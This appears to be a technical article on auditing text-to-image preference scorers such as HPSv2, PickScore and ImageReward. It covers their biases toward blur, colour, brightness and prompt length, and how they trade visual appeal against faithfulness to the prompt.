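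To test how much detail a scorer can use, the auditor shrinks a 1,024-pixel picture to 512, 224 and 112 pixels, enlarges each copy back to full size and scores them all. If the scorer works at 224 pixels, the first two copies should score almost the same as the original, and only the 112-pixel copy should show a clear change. A change at 512 would point to the resizing method, since the scorer never receives the detail that this copy lacks. A 224-pixel scorer may still give high-resolution generators higher average scores, but the cause must be some other difference in their pictures, such as better composition.

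Scorers built on vision-language models can work with finer detail. Qwen2-VL, the base model of HPSv3, accepts pictures of different sizes and divides larger ones into more patches, but the software usually caps the number of pixels. For example, a cap of 200,704 pixels would shrink a 1,024 by 1,024 picture to 448 by 448, which still removes patterns that repeat more often than about every five pixels. The same scorer could give different results for sharpness under different caps, so an audit should use the cap that applies in practice.

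### Blur and hue on real faces

The clearest results on sharpness come from Xu, who added hue and blur edits as controls in the study of skin lightness, using the same 210 face photographs. The hue edit rotated all colours in the a*b* plane by 10, 20 or 30 degrees in either direction without changing lightness. The blur edit applied a Gaussian blur of up to σ = 3 on one side of its scale, and on the other it shrank the picture and enlarged it again.

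The results again use the fidelity index, which is positive when the edits lowered the score and negative when they raised it. Both sides of the blur scale make the picture softer, so a positive index shows that softening lowers the score, but not whether sharpening would raise it.

The table also gives the share of raters that each preference scorer predicts would choose the edited copy over the original. As before, the HPSv2 shares assume that Xu's figures are plain cosines and that the learned scale is 100. The ImageReward shares assume that its published scores keep roughly the scale used in training.

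| Scorer | Hue index | Predicted to prefer rotated hue | Blur index | Predicted to prefer blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | +0.032 | – | +0.436 | – |
| PickScore | +0.095 | 48% | −0.354 | 59% |
| HPSv2 | −0.0039 | 60% | −0.0132 | 79% |
| ImageReward | −0.040 | 51% | +0.162 | 46% |

All eight confidence intervals exclude zero. The LAION predictor penalized blur about six times as much as the skin-lightness shift (ratio 5.93, confidence interval 4.78 to 7.81). This predictor is clearly sensitive to softness, but the ratio depends on the strengths Xu chose, and the blur covered the whole picture while the lightness shift covered only the skin.

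PickScore rewarded strong blur, but its scores rose only once σ reached about 2, so it may not reward slight softening. HPSv2's reward for blur is nearly four times PickScore's on the preference scale, although it looks tiny in the table. The size of that reward depends on the assumed scale, but HPSv2 rewards blur whichever scale is used. That it rewards blur at all is surprising, because its guidelines instructed raters to rank a clean image above a blurred one.

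Two of the four scorers did not reward sharpness in these photographs, contrary to the belief that scorers favour it. One possible explanation is that blur smooths skin and hides blemishes, which would make the effect specific to faces. Another is that softened photographs look more like the generated pictures that make up most of both scorers' training data. Repeating the test on landscapes and on generated images would help to distinguish between these explanations.

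The hue results are harder to interpret because the index averages two opposite rotations. HPSv2's negative value could mean it gives slightly higher scores to unusual colours in general. It could also come from a large score increase in one direction, such as towards red, that outweighs a small decrease in the other. Reporting the two directions separately would show which explanation is right.

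Xu did not change the brightness of whole pictures. The closest test is the placebo edit, which lightened or darkened everything except the skin. Averaged over both directions, it lowered the scores of the LAION predictor and PickScore, had no clear effect on ImageReward (original minus edited was +0.010, with an interval that includes zero) and slightly raised HPSv2's score (−0.0020, equivalent to a prediction that about 55% of raters would choose the edited copy). For the LAION predictor and PickScore, this argues against a simple rule that brighter pictures score higher.

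*FLUX 1 Krea* describes the LAION predictor as biased towards bright images, soft textures and blurred backgrounds. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Xu's results, because a portrait with a sharp face and a soft background differs from one that is blurred all over, and bright pictures in a large collection may score well for reasons other than brightness. To test the claim about backgrounds, an auditor could compare the scores of two copies of an image, one with only the background blurred and one with only the subject blurred.

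### Saturation and guidance strength

*Guidance Matters* (2026) changed the saturation of 20 random photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, to several levels and measured the rank correlation between saturation and score. The correlation was positive for most of the images. The study's main comparisons use HPSv2, ImageReward, an aesthetic predictor, PickScore and CLIPScore.

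This is the best direct support for the common belief, though 20 photographs are few. A rank correlation also measures only whether the order is consistent. Scores of 20.00, 20.01, 20.02 and 20.03 at four rising levels of saturation give a perfect correlation of 1, even though the Bradley-Terry formula would predict an almost even split between raters. The correlation will also tend to be positive if a scorer gives faded colours lower scores but its scores don't change with increases above the original saturation. An auditor testing whether garish colours score higher therefore needs the score changes above the original saturation separately from those below it.

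The same study ran a second test with images generated at different guidance strengths. Guidance controls how strongly the prompt steers a diffusion model. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without prompt + ω × (with prompt − without prompt)

The formula has the same form as the editing formula above, but its reference is the prediction made without the prompt. High values of ω often produce oversaturated, high-contrast pictures. They also change the composition and can make a picture match its prompt better, so a score that rises with ω is much weaker evidence about the effect of colour than a score that rises when photographs are re-saturated.

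Guidance still matters when comparing generators. A new method that acts like a higher ω can outscore an older one even if raising ω in the older one would give the same gain. *Guidance Matters* found that most methods won fewer comparisons once the evaluation took this into account, and that the problem remained with HPSv3. An auditor can check for it by scoring the older generator at several guidance strengths before crediting the new one with an improvement.

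### HPSv2 and PickScore in inpainting

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that scorers differ in the colours and brightness they reward. The study used inpainting models, which fill in a masked part of a picture. For each prompt and masked image, the team generated 16 fillings and used a scorer to pick the best and the worst. They then trained two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, to produce more pictures like the best ones. They did this with each of nine scorers and inspected examples of the output. Training on HPSv2's choices led to bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while training on PickScore's choices led to dim, simple pictures with muted colours.

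The 2025 evidence for these directions was visual inspection. In an extended version, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the same directions and add ratings by GPT-4:

| Inpainting model | Scorer used for training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
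| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The order is the same for both models, but the gap in colour falls from 10.6 points with BrushNet to 1.2 with FLUX.1 Fill, so the size of the difference depends heavily on the generator. Yuan and colleagues note that BrushNet's pictures are vibrant to begin with and FLUX.1 Fill's are plain, and that each model gave more pleasing results with the scorer that countered its usual style.

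These ratings don't include the untrained models, so they show that PickScore favours bright, vivid pictures less than HPSv2 does, but not whether it favours dim ones. Its training data suggest that it is indifferent to colour and brightness. GPT-4 rated 1,000 pairs from each scorer's dataset. In the HPSv2 data, the winning images scored 4.1 points higher than the losing ones for colour and 1.4 points higher for brightness. In Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's dataset, the differences were −0.2 and less than 0.01.

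The same experiment could provide stronger evidence with little extra work. Brightness and saturation can be computed from pixels, so there is no need to use a language model to rate them. Comparing each scorer's winners with the average of the 16 candidates would also show what the scorers select for before any training.

### Colour drift after training

Reports of garish pictures from trained generators are common, but they are weaker evidence about the scorers. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) write that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. They also mention oversaturation with HPSv2.1 and underexposure with CLIPScore. They treat these as known tendencies and do not measure them on fixed pairs of images.

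Their account of training suggests why colour might drift even if other features affect the score more. Passing a scorer's feedback back through all the denoising steps takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, so many methods adjust only the last few steps. By then the layout is largely settled, and those steps mainly refine texture and colour. A generator trained this way can raise its score mostly by changing texture and colour, so a scorer's small colour preference that would rarely decide between two ordinary pictures could have a large effect.

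The reports on PickScore also show how much the outcome depends on the setup. One describes purple images and the other muted colours. Both could be true, since the first concerns hue and the second saturation, but an auditor couldn't use either to predict how PickScore would rank two versions of one photograph. Xu's hue test can't confirm that PickScore favours purple, because it averages the rotations in both directions.

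Shen, Li and colleagues also cite two earlier projects that found existing scorers biased towards smooth pictures with little detail. This claim contradicts the belief that scorers rate crisp pictures higher. It fits Xu's blur results for PickScore and HPSv2, but not those for the LAION predictor and ImageReward.

### HPSv3 and other vision-language scorers

Evidence on HPSv3 is mostly indirect. Its developers, Ma and colleagues, trained the same generator with each of four scorers and report more natural saturation and smoother lighting with HPSv3 than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. They were judging their own scorer by the generator's images, so the result suggests at most that HPSv3 pushes a generator less strongly towards vivid colour than the other three do.

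HPSv3 appears to favour clean, well-exposed images. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) compares photographs that have deliberate flaws with clean generated images, scoring both images in each pair against a prompt that asks for the flaw. On a scale of roughly 0 to 15, HPSv3 scored the clean image about 8 points higher when the prompt asked for intentional blur, and also when it asked for extreme exposure. However, the two images differ in much more than focus or exposure. Blurring the clean image by graded amounts would show how much of the gap is due to blur.

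*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested controlled edits on general vision-language models given written instructions to grade how well a picture matches its prompt. The study used 500 generated pictures of five types: people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. In the main results for five models, brightening the pictures raised the average score in 22 of 25 combinations of model and picture type. For example, GPT-4.1's average for pictures of people rose from 1.65 to 1.72. Gamma correction, which changes the mid-tones and contrast, raised the average in 23 of the 25. Any such rise is a bias, because the models were supposed to grade how well the picture matches its prompt.

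The rise from brightening may have little to do with brightness, though. The study also added black borders as a placebo, since they don't change the picture itself. Across four picture types, GPT-4.1-mini's scores rose by 10.4% with the borders and by 5.9% with brightening. The study did not darken any pictures, so the results don't show that these models favour light over dark. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes did not reduce the rise from brightening, which was then 6.2%.

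Unlike these models, HPSv3 learned its scores from human choices. Ban, Hsu and colleagues describe a newer scorer of this kind in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on about 5 million votes and randomly varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and noise of the training images to make the scores less sensitive to them.

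### Conclusions for each scorer

None of the tests above changes contrast alone or sharpens a picture, so the belief that these scorers favour high contrast remains untested. For the other properties, the evidence supports different conclusions for different scorers.

| Scorer | Colour | Brightness | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | Small penalty for rotated hues | Lower scores when surroundings change, averaged over both directions | Strong penalty for blur on faces |
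| PickScore | Small penalty for rotated hues; weaker taste for vivid colour than HPSv2 | Lower scores when surroundings change; a taste for dim pictures is unproven | Rewards strong blur on faces |
| HPSv2 | Probably favours vivid colour | Probably favours bright pictures, mainly on evidence from trained generators | Rewards blur on faces, probably more than PickScore |
| ImageReward | Very small reward for rotated hues | No clear response to lighter or darker surroundings | Moderate penalty for blur on faces |
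| HPSv3 | Affected by guidance strength; no separate result for saturation | Favours normal exposure in unmatched pictures | Favours clean pictures over blurred ones in unmatched pictures |

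## Testing prompt length and unrequested detail

A longer prompt can change an image's score when the image stays the same, and extra detail in an image can change its score when the prompt stays the same. These two effects are easy to confuse because a longer prompt usually also produces a more detailed image. Suppose a scorer rates a plain and a detailed picture of a dog, once with the prompt "a dog" and once with a long prompt describing the detailed picture:

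| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain picture | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Detailed picture | 21.8 | 21.3 |

With the short prompt, the unrequested detail lowers the score by 0.2 points. Lengthening the prompt lowers the plain picture's score by 1.5 points and the detailed picture's by 0.5. An auditor who scores each picture with the prompt that produced it compares 22.0 for the plain picture with 21.3 for the detailed one. This 0.7-point gap combines the effects of prompt length and added detail, so the auditor can't tell how large either effect is.

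### Lower scores for enriched pictures

The main evidence that scorers penalize unrequested detail comes from *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used language models to add description and style to 800 prompts drawn from DiffusionDB, a collection of users' prompts, and from COCO captions. For example, a prompt for an oil painting of a dog lifting weights gained a gym, a dramatic angle and Rembrandt lighting. Six generators produced pictures from both versions. Each cell gives the average score for the original prompts, then for the enriched ones.

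| Generator | CLIP similarity | ImageReward | PickScore | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.689 → 20.395 | 5.884 → 6.169 |
| SDXL | 0.367 → 0.338 | 0.719 → 0.687 | 21.853 → 21.789 | 6.446 → 6.857 |
| SD3.5-Turbo | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.955 → 0.914 | 22.034 → 22.012 | 6.555 → 6.780 |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo | 0.356 → 0.334 | 1.038 → 0.955 | 21.950 → 21.853 | 6.403 → 6.704 |
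| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.349 → 0.335 | 0.974 → 0.893 | 21.739 → 21.657 | 6.439 → 6.691 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 → 0.326 | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.021 → 21.899 | 6.642 → 6.846 |

In Ba and colleagues' tests, every existing scorer that uses the prompt, including HPSv2 and BLIP's image–text matching score, gave the enriched pictures a lower average score. The LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, gave them a higher one. Ba and colleagues take the higher LAION score as confirmation that the enriched pictures are richer and closer to human taste, but they did not ask people to compare these pictures.

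They also don't state outright which prompt they used to score the enriched pictures. They presumably used the short prompt throughout, since they say the problem arises "for the same prompt", when complex images are paired with simple prompts. If they scored each picture with its own prompt, the drops mix the two effects, as in the dog example. *PromptSculptor* (2025), which tests another method of expanding prompts, states that its CLIP score uses the original prompt, and the unexpanded prompts scored highest on that measure too. Yet its expanded prompts had the best PickScore and a human preference score of 80.12%, against 69.85% for the originals. If PickScore also used the original prompt, its PickScore result conflicts with the drops that Ba and colleagues found.

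Most of the drops are small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the drops in ImageReward and PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 each correspond to about 43% of raters choosing the enriched picture. On the other five generators, they correspond to between 47% and 50%.

Some of the drop may reflect real errors in the images, because a generator can leave out requested content when the prompt gets longer. In *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026), the average CLIP score fell from 31.65 for unaltered prompts to 30.17 with one rewriting method and 26.26 with another. Both methods made the pictures more attractive but less faithful to the prompt. Ba and colleagues had experts check 1,000 examples from their training data and found that 95% of the images met the requirements. But those images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which follows prompts much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator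 whose ImageReward and PickScore results fell the most.

### Why extra detail might lower similarity

Ba and colleagues explain the drops with an argument from information theory. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v;t), and the rest, I(v|t). They then approximate CLIP's similarity as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) × (I(v;t) + I(v|t)))

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A picture that shows all 4 and adds 1 more scores 4/√(4 × 5), or 0.89. If it adds 12, it scores 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50. A picture that shows only half the prompt and adds nothing scores 2/√(4 × 2), or 0.71, which is higher than the score of the picture that shows all 4 units and adds 12.

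This is an analogy, not a derivation, so the angle between CLIP's vectors may not follow the formula. The image vector may not include the added detail at all, because CLIP's training only rewards keeping information that helps match images with captions.

For preference scorers, the argument also leaves out what they learned from raters. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, averaged the text vectors of many prompts to find the direction they have in common, V. With p for a prompt's text vector and p⊥ for what remains after removing the common direction, the score splits into two parts:

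score = v · p⊥ + η (v · V)

The first part measures how well the image matches this particular prompt. In the second part, v · V depends only on the image, and η is the prompt's component along V. The value of v · V was strongly positive in PickScore and close to zero in plain CLIP. In PickScore, it was high for well-organized pictures with rich detail and low for dull ones with large blank areas. Unrequested detail can therefore lower the first part of a preference scorer's score and raise the second, so the total could rise or fall.

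### The ICT and HP scores

Ba and colleagues propose two replacement scores. The image-contained-text (ICT) score is meant to measure the share of the prompt's content that the image shows, I(v;t)/I(t). The two pictures that show all 4 units would both score 1, however much else they contain. The high-preference (HP) score rates the image without using the prompt. ICT-HP is the product of the two scores.

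To train them, the team built the Pick-High dataset. They enriched 360,000 short prompts from Pick-a-Pic, using a small language model to suggest styles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to refine the result. They then generated one picture from each enriched prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and added it to a pair that a Pick-a-Pic user had already judged. The new picture ranks first, the user's chosen picture second, and the rejected one third.

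The ICT label for the chosen picture with the short prompt is

min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1)

where θ is a threshold. If θ were 0.35, similarities of 0.35 and 0.45 would both earn a 1, and 0.28 would earn 0.8. The rejected picture gets a label by the same formula, but never a higher one than the chosen picture. The new picture always gets a 1, with either prompt. A CLIP model learns to reproduce these labels, while the HP model learns to put the three pictures in order.

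The claimed gain in accuracy of over 10% comes from this comparison:

| Scorer | User's choice over rejected picture | New picture over user's choice | New picture over rejected picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.29% | 52.80% | 63.79% | 60.30% |
| ImageReward | 64.58% | 58.02% | 68.84% | 63.81% |
| HPSv2 | 66.98% | 71.63% | 80.04% | 72.88% |
| PickScore | 74.80% | 75.37% | 86.94% | 79.04% |
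| ICT-HP | 66.42% | 100% | 100% | 88.84% |

ICT-HP leads PickScore by 9.8 percentage points on average, or about 12% in relative terms, but it trails by 8.4 points in the first column, the only one with real human choices. The other two columns measure agreement with the team's assumption that the new picture is always best.

Every new picture came from the same generator, so a model could reach 100% by recognizing that generator's output rather than by rewarding detail. The six-generator experiment supports this suspicion. Enriching the prompt changed the average ICT score by at most 0.02, and on SD3.5-Large-Turbo the score fell slightly. Differences between generators were far larger, with averages from 0.667 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.943 for SD3.5-Large-Turbo.

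Some human evidence supports using the new scores as training rewards. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, and the generator trained with ICT-HP won 67.3% of comparisons against the untrained generator and 71.4% against one trained on PickScore.

### Do scorers favour detail or penalize it?

The same table weakens the claim that existing scorers penalize rich pictures. PickScore and HPSv2 ranked the new picture above the user's choice more than 70% of the time, and even plain CLIP did so slightly more than half the time. But the new pictures also came from a better generator, so this doesn't prove that the scorers favour detail. When the generator stayed the same, their averages fell a little.

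Results from training are mixed too. Ba and colleagues warn that existing scorers push strong generators towards sparse pictures, but they observe that training on PickScore increased detail and also distorted style and colour. The belief that scorers favour detail and the finding that they penalize it could both be right, if detail raises the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt and lowers the part that does.

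A fair test would add detail to an existing picture instead of generating a new one, so that the prompt, subject, layout and generator stay the same. The auditor starts with a picture that satisfies a short prompt, masks the requested subject to protect it from changes, and uses an inpainting model to add increasing amounts of objects or ornament to the background. As a control, the auditor has the model repaint the same region without adding anything. These edits add content, whereas the sharpness edits in the previous section changed only how crisply existing content appears. The prompt should not ask for simplicity, because ornament around "a simple black hexagon" is a fault.

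Scoring both pictures with the short prompt and with a long prompt that mentions the additions gives the four values in the dog example. A scorer that penalizes detail only when the prompt doesn't request it will score the plain picture higher with the short prompt and the detailed picture higher with the long one. If the plain picture scores higher with both prompts, the inpainting may have damaged the image, or the scorer may not be using the end of the long prompt.

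### The 77-token limit

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Start and end markers take up two, leaving 75 for the prompt, and the tokenizer discards any prompt text beyond that. PickScore, HPSv2 and other scorers fine-tuned from CLIP have the same limit. ImageReward uses BLIP's tokenizer, and its released code cuts the prompt at 35 tokens.

One long prompt from the benchmark in *TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) opens with four sentences about an astronaut. The table counts each word or punctuation mark as one token. These counts are minimums because the tokenizer splits rarer words into more than one token.

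| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | 1 |
| A lone astronaut guards an abandoned space station | 21 | 22 |
| The astronaut wears a worn, tattered suit | 30 | 52 |
| The helmet's visor reflects a nearby star | 22 | 74 |
| Inside, the astronaut tends a garden | 2 of the sentence | 76 |
| End marker | 1 | 77 |

The scorer receives only "Inside the" from the fourth sentence, so it misses the request for a garden and treats the garden in a faithful picture as unrequested detail. An auditor can confirm the cut by replacing the garden in the prompt with a burning control room and scoring the same picture again. If the score changes at all, the scorer is using text beyond the limit.

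The useful length may be much shorter. *Long-CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP's accuracy at finding the right image for a caption grew only slowly after the first 20 tokens. *SPECS* (2025) found that CLIPScore agreed reasonably well with human judgement on captions under 60 tokens, and recommended another metric for longer ones. But longer captions don't necessarily score lower. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) found no correlation between CLIPScore and the length of human-written image descriptions.

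### What longer text windows change

*Long-CLIP* also extends the limit, to 248 tokens. It keeps CLIP's first 20 position codes, which mark where each token stands, and stretches the other 57 by a factor of four, as *β-CLIP* (2025) describes. But a model may not use all of the longer window. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that models trained with Long-CLIP's method still depend on the opening summary sentence and do significantly worse if it is moved or removed.

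Another option is to score each sentence separately and average the results. Liu and colleagues tested this by using scorers to pick the right image out of 5,000 for a long description. PickScore's success rate fell from 54.0% with the first 77 tokens to 31.8% with averaging, probably because averaging blurs what is specific to each sentence but preserves the common direction V, so the image's general appeal counts for more. Removing V raised PickScore's success rate to 64.0% with averaging and 67.6% without. Once V was removed, averaging helped only Denscore, their own scorer trained on separate sentences, raising its success rate from 87.2% to 91.9%.

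Wang and colleagues tested the common scorers on prompts averaging more than 250 words. Fifteen annotators compared pairs of pictures from 13 generators and chose the picture that followed the prompt better, which gave 12,832 pairs without ties.

| Scorer | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| MPS | 47.8% |
| CLIPScore | 48.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 49.3% |
| PickScore | 49.4% |
| ImageReward | 50.8% |
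| VQAScore | 58.2% |
| TIT-Score | 66.4% |

The first five perform close to chance. Truncation is one plausible cause. Another, for the preference scorers, is that they also reward appeal, while these annotators judged only faithfulness. VQAScore does better because its language model handles longer text, though 58% is modest. HPSv3's base model also accepts long prompts, but Wang and colleagues did not test HPSv3.

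For TIT-Score, a vision-language model describes the picture in 250 to 350 words, and a text model compares the description with the prompt. This suits long prompts, but with a short prompt, most of the description would cover things that aren't in the prompt, which could bring back the penalty for unrequested detail.

When asked directly for a numeric score, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 32B agreed with the annotators on only 4.1% of pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to unstable scoring, but unstable scores would produce about 50% agreement. More likely, the model gave both pictures the same score in most pairs and the evaluation counted ties as errors.

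### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Training on pairs that share a prompt leaves the level of scores under different prompts undetermined, and the formula of Liu and colleagues shows one way the level can shift. Suppose v · V is 25 for a picture on PickScore's scale, and the picture matches two prompts equally well, with v · p⊥ at 4 for both. If η is 0.65 for one prompt and 0.75 for the other, the scores are

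4 + 0.65 × 25 = 20.25

4 + 0.75 × 25 = 22.75

The 2.5-point gap here comes only from the prompt's wording. Between two pictures with the same prompt, a gap that size would mean that 92% of raters prefer the higher-scoring one. The prompt also changes how much appeal affects the score. If two pictures differ by 2 points in v · V, their scores differ by 1.3 with the first prompt and 1.5 with the second.

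Inputs other than the prompt can have a similar effect. HPSv3++, a 2026 successor to HPSv3, also takes a number indicating how far a generator's training has progressed. When Ma and colleagues changed only that number from 0 to 1, the spread of scores for the same Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures grew from 0.72 to 1.05.

A low average score on long prompts is therefore weak evidence that a generator handles them badly, and a single cutoff for many prompts can reject pictures because of how their prompts are worded. An auditor can still compare two generators on the same list of prompts, because each prompt shifts both scores. For a tool that rewrites prompts, the auditor should use the user's original prompt to score the pictures made before and after rewriting, and check separately that the rewritten prompt kept everything the user requested.

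## Measuring the weight of visual appeal against faithfulness to the prompt

A preference scorer gives a picture a single score that reflects both how attractive it is and how well it matches the prompt. An auditor can measure how much each counts by scoring four matched versions of a picture. None of the studies below includes that test, but they offer indirect evidence that ImageReward gives more weight to faithfulness than PickScore does.

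### Why one number implies an exchange rate

Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a white wall". One picture is a dull snapshot of a red bicycle, and the other is a beautiful picture of a blue one. A scorer that returns one number must rank one picture above the other or call them equal. Across many such pairs, its rankings imply a rate at which attractiveness makes up for missing content. The simplest model of this is

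score = constant for the prompt + a × appeal + b × faithfulness

The exchange rate a/b is the amount of faithfulness that one unit of appeal can replace. An aesthetic predictor has b = 0 because it ignores the prompt, and an ideal faithfulness scorer has a = 0. Preference scorers fall in between, and their developers rarely choose the rate directly. Even Wu and colleagues, who put appeal first in the HPSv2 guidelines, don't state how much more attractive a picture must be to beat a more faithful one.

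### The two-by-two test

The auditor starts with an attractive picture that matches a prompt for a red bicycle, then recolours the bicycle blue to make an unfaithful version. The auditor also makes a less attractive copy of each picture by applying the same edit to both, such as adding harsh lighting and a slight tilt. One group of people rates the appeal of all four pictures without seeing the prompt, and another group judges whether each picture matches the prompt. The recolouring should change only the faithfulness ratings, and the lighting and tilt should change only the appeal ratings.

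These scores are invented:

| | Appealing | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (red bicycle) | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| Unfaithful (blue bicycle) | 21.8 | 20.7 |

If appeal and faithfulness are each coded as 0 or 1, fitting the model amounts to averaging differences:

a = ½ [(22.5 − 21.2) + (21.8 − 20.7)] = 1.2

b = ½ [(22.5 − 21.8) + (21.2 − 20.7)] = 0.6

The exchange rate is 2, so visual appeal adds twice as much to the score as the correct colour does. The attractive blue bicycle outscores the plain red one by a − b, or 0.6 points. On PickScore's scale, a gap of that size predicts that 65% of raters would choose the picture with the wrong colour.

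Appeal adds 1.3 points to the red bicycle and 1.1 to the blue one, so the simple model fits reasonably well here. If those two numbers differed widely, no single exchange rate between appeal and faithfulness would describe the scorer. The ICT-HP score of Ba and colleagues has no single rate by design, because it multiplies a content score by an appeal score. The same gain in appeal therefore raises the score less when the picture shows less of the prompt.

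The recolouring may also affect appeal, because blue bicycles might score higher whatever the prompt. The auditor can check by scoring the same pictures with a prompt that asks for a blue bicycle. Suppose the red one leads by 0.6 points with the first prompt and the blue one leads by 1.0 with the second. The average, 0.8, is a better estimate of b, and the scorer's general bias towards blue is 0.2. Each difference uses only one prompt, so it doesn't matter that scores are not comparable across prompts. If a stays at 1.2, the corrected exchange rate is 1.5.

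The exchange rate a/b depends on the edits, since a stronger beautification would raise a, so rates are comparable only when they come from the same pictures. The scorer's units cancel in a/b, so HPSv2 gives the same rate whether the auditor uses the plain cosine or the cosine times 100. The auditor can also ask people which picture of each pair they prefer and fit the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same two terms, to their choices. If the raters' rate is 0.8 and the scorer's is 2, the scorer gives appeal more weight relative to faithfulness than those raters do.

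A real test needs many prompts and many kinds of error, and the bootstrap should resample whole prompts. When b is close to zero, small changes in it cause large changes in a/b, so the auditor should report a and b as well as their ratio.

### How correlated data blur the rate

An auditor could instead fit the same model by regression to an existing collection of rated pictures, but the two ratings tend to be correlated because better generators usually produce pictures that are both more attractive and more faithful. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard errors of a and b are about 2.3 times as large as they would be with uncorrelated ratings and the same number of pictures. When the ratings are correlated, errors in measuring faithfulness also cause some of its effect to be attributed to appeal. The two-by-two set avoids the correlation because all four combinations are equally common.

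The same correlation affects what a scorer learns. Suppose the winner of every training pair is one unit ahead on both visual appeal and faithfulness. A scorer with a = 1.2 and b = 0.6 gives the winner a lead of 1.8 points and predicts that 86% of raters will choose it. A scorer with a = 0.2 and b = 1.6 makes the same prediction. Their predictions would differ only on pairs in which one picture is more attractive and the other more faithful. If such pairs are rare, the exchange rate may depend mostly on the base model and on which property is easier to learn.

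Data cleaning can make pairs with one more faithful image and one more attractive image even rarer. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and trained only on pairs where the raters' agreement exceeded a 95% confidence level. Raters are likely to disagree when faithfulness and appeal conflict, so this filter probably removed many of the most informative pairs. A scorer trained on the rest could predict choices on similar test data very well and still weight appeal and faithfulness differently from its raters.

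### What noise optimization reveals about four scorers

Optimizing pictures against different scorers gives a rough idea of what each one rewards. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, developed a fast form of noise optimization for this purpose. They use generators that produce a picture in one step, which makes it practical to calculate how a small change in the starting noise would change the score. The method draws random noise ε, generates a picture, scores it, and moves the noise in the direction that raises the score:

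new ε = ε + η × gradient of [K(ε) + Σ λᵢ × scoreᵢ]

Here η is the step size and λᵢ is the weight of scorer i. The term K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2, where d is the number of values in the noise, is largest when the noise has the length typical of random noise. This discourages the optimization from moving toward noise unlike what the generator was trained on. After 50 steps, the method keeps the highest-scoring picture it produced.

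Eyring and colleagues compared scorers on SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They measured attribute binding (whether each object has its requested colour, shape or texture) and used the LAION predictor to measure visual appeal.

| Scorer optimized | Colour | Shape | Texture | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
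| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

ImageReward raised colour binding by 0.221, compared with 0.083 for PickScore. The aesthetic score fell slightly with ImageReward and rose slightly with PickScore. But PickScore also improved all three kinds of binding, so it responds to faithfulness too. Using all four scorers together improved binding the most and also raised the aesthetic score. This generator could therefore produce images that were better on both measures, and how a scorer weighs appeal against faithfulness matters only when no candidate image is best on both.

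These results are from 2024 and have two weaknesses as evidence of how the scorers weigh visual appeal against faithfulness. First, the scorers may have moved the noise by different amounts. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025), which extended the method, found that ImageReward's gradients were initially about five times as large as those of HPS, a scorer in the same family as HPSv2. Second, the benchmark measures binding with a question-answering version of BLIP, which is also ImageReward's base model, so some of ImageReward's lead could come from errors the two models share.

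### Agreement with human ratings of faithfulness

Kasaei and colleagues also compared scorers with human ratings, which avoids the problem of the shared base model. They used pictures from six older generators and methods in the T2I-CompBench++ benchmark, where people had already rated how well each picture matched its prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and human ratings for colour, and the average across the benchmark's eight prompt categories.

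| Scorer | Colour | Average of eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| PickScore | 0.263 | 0.30 |
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.34 |
| ImageReward | 0.580 | 0.51 |
| VQAScore | 0.678 | 0.53 |

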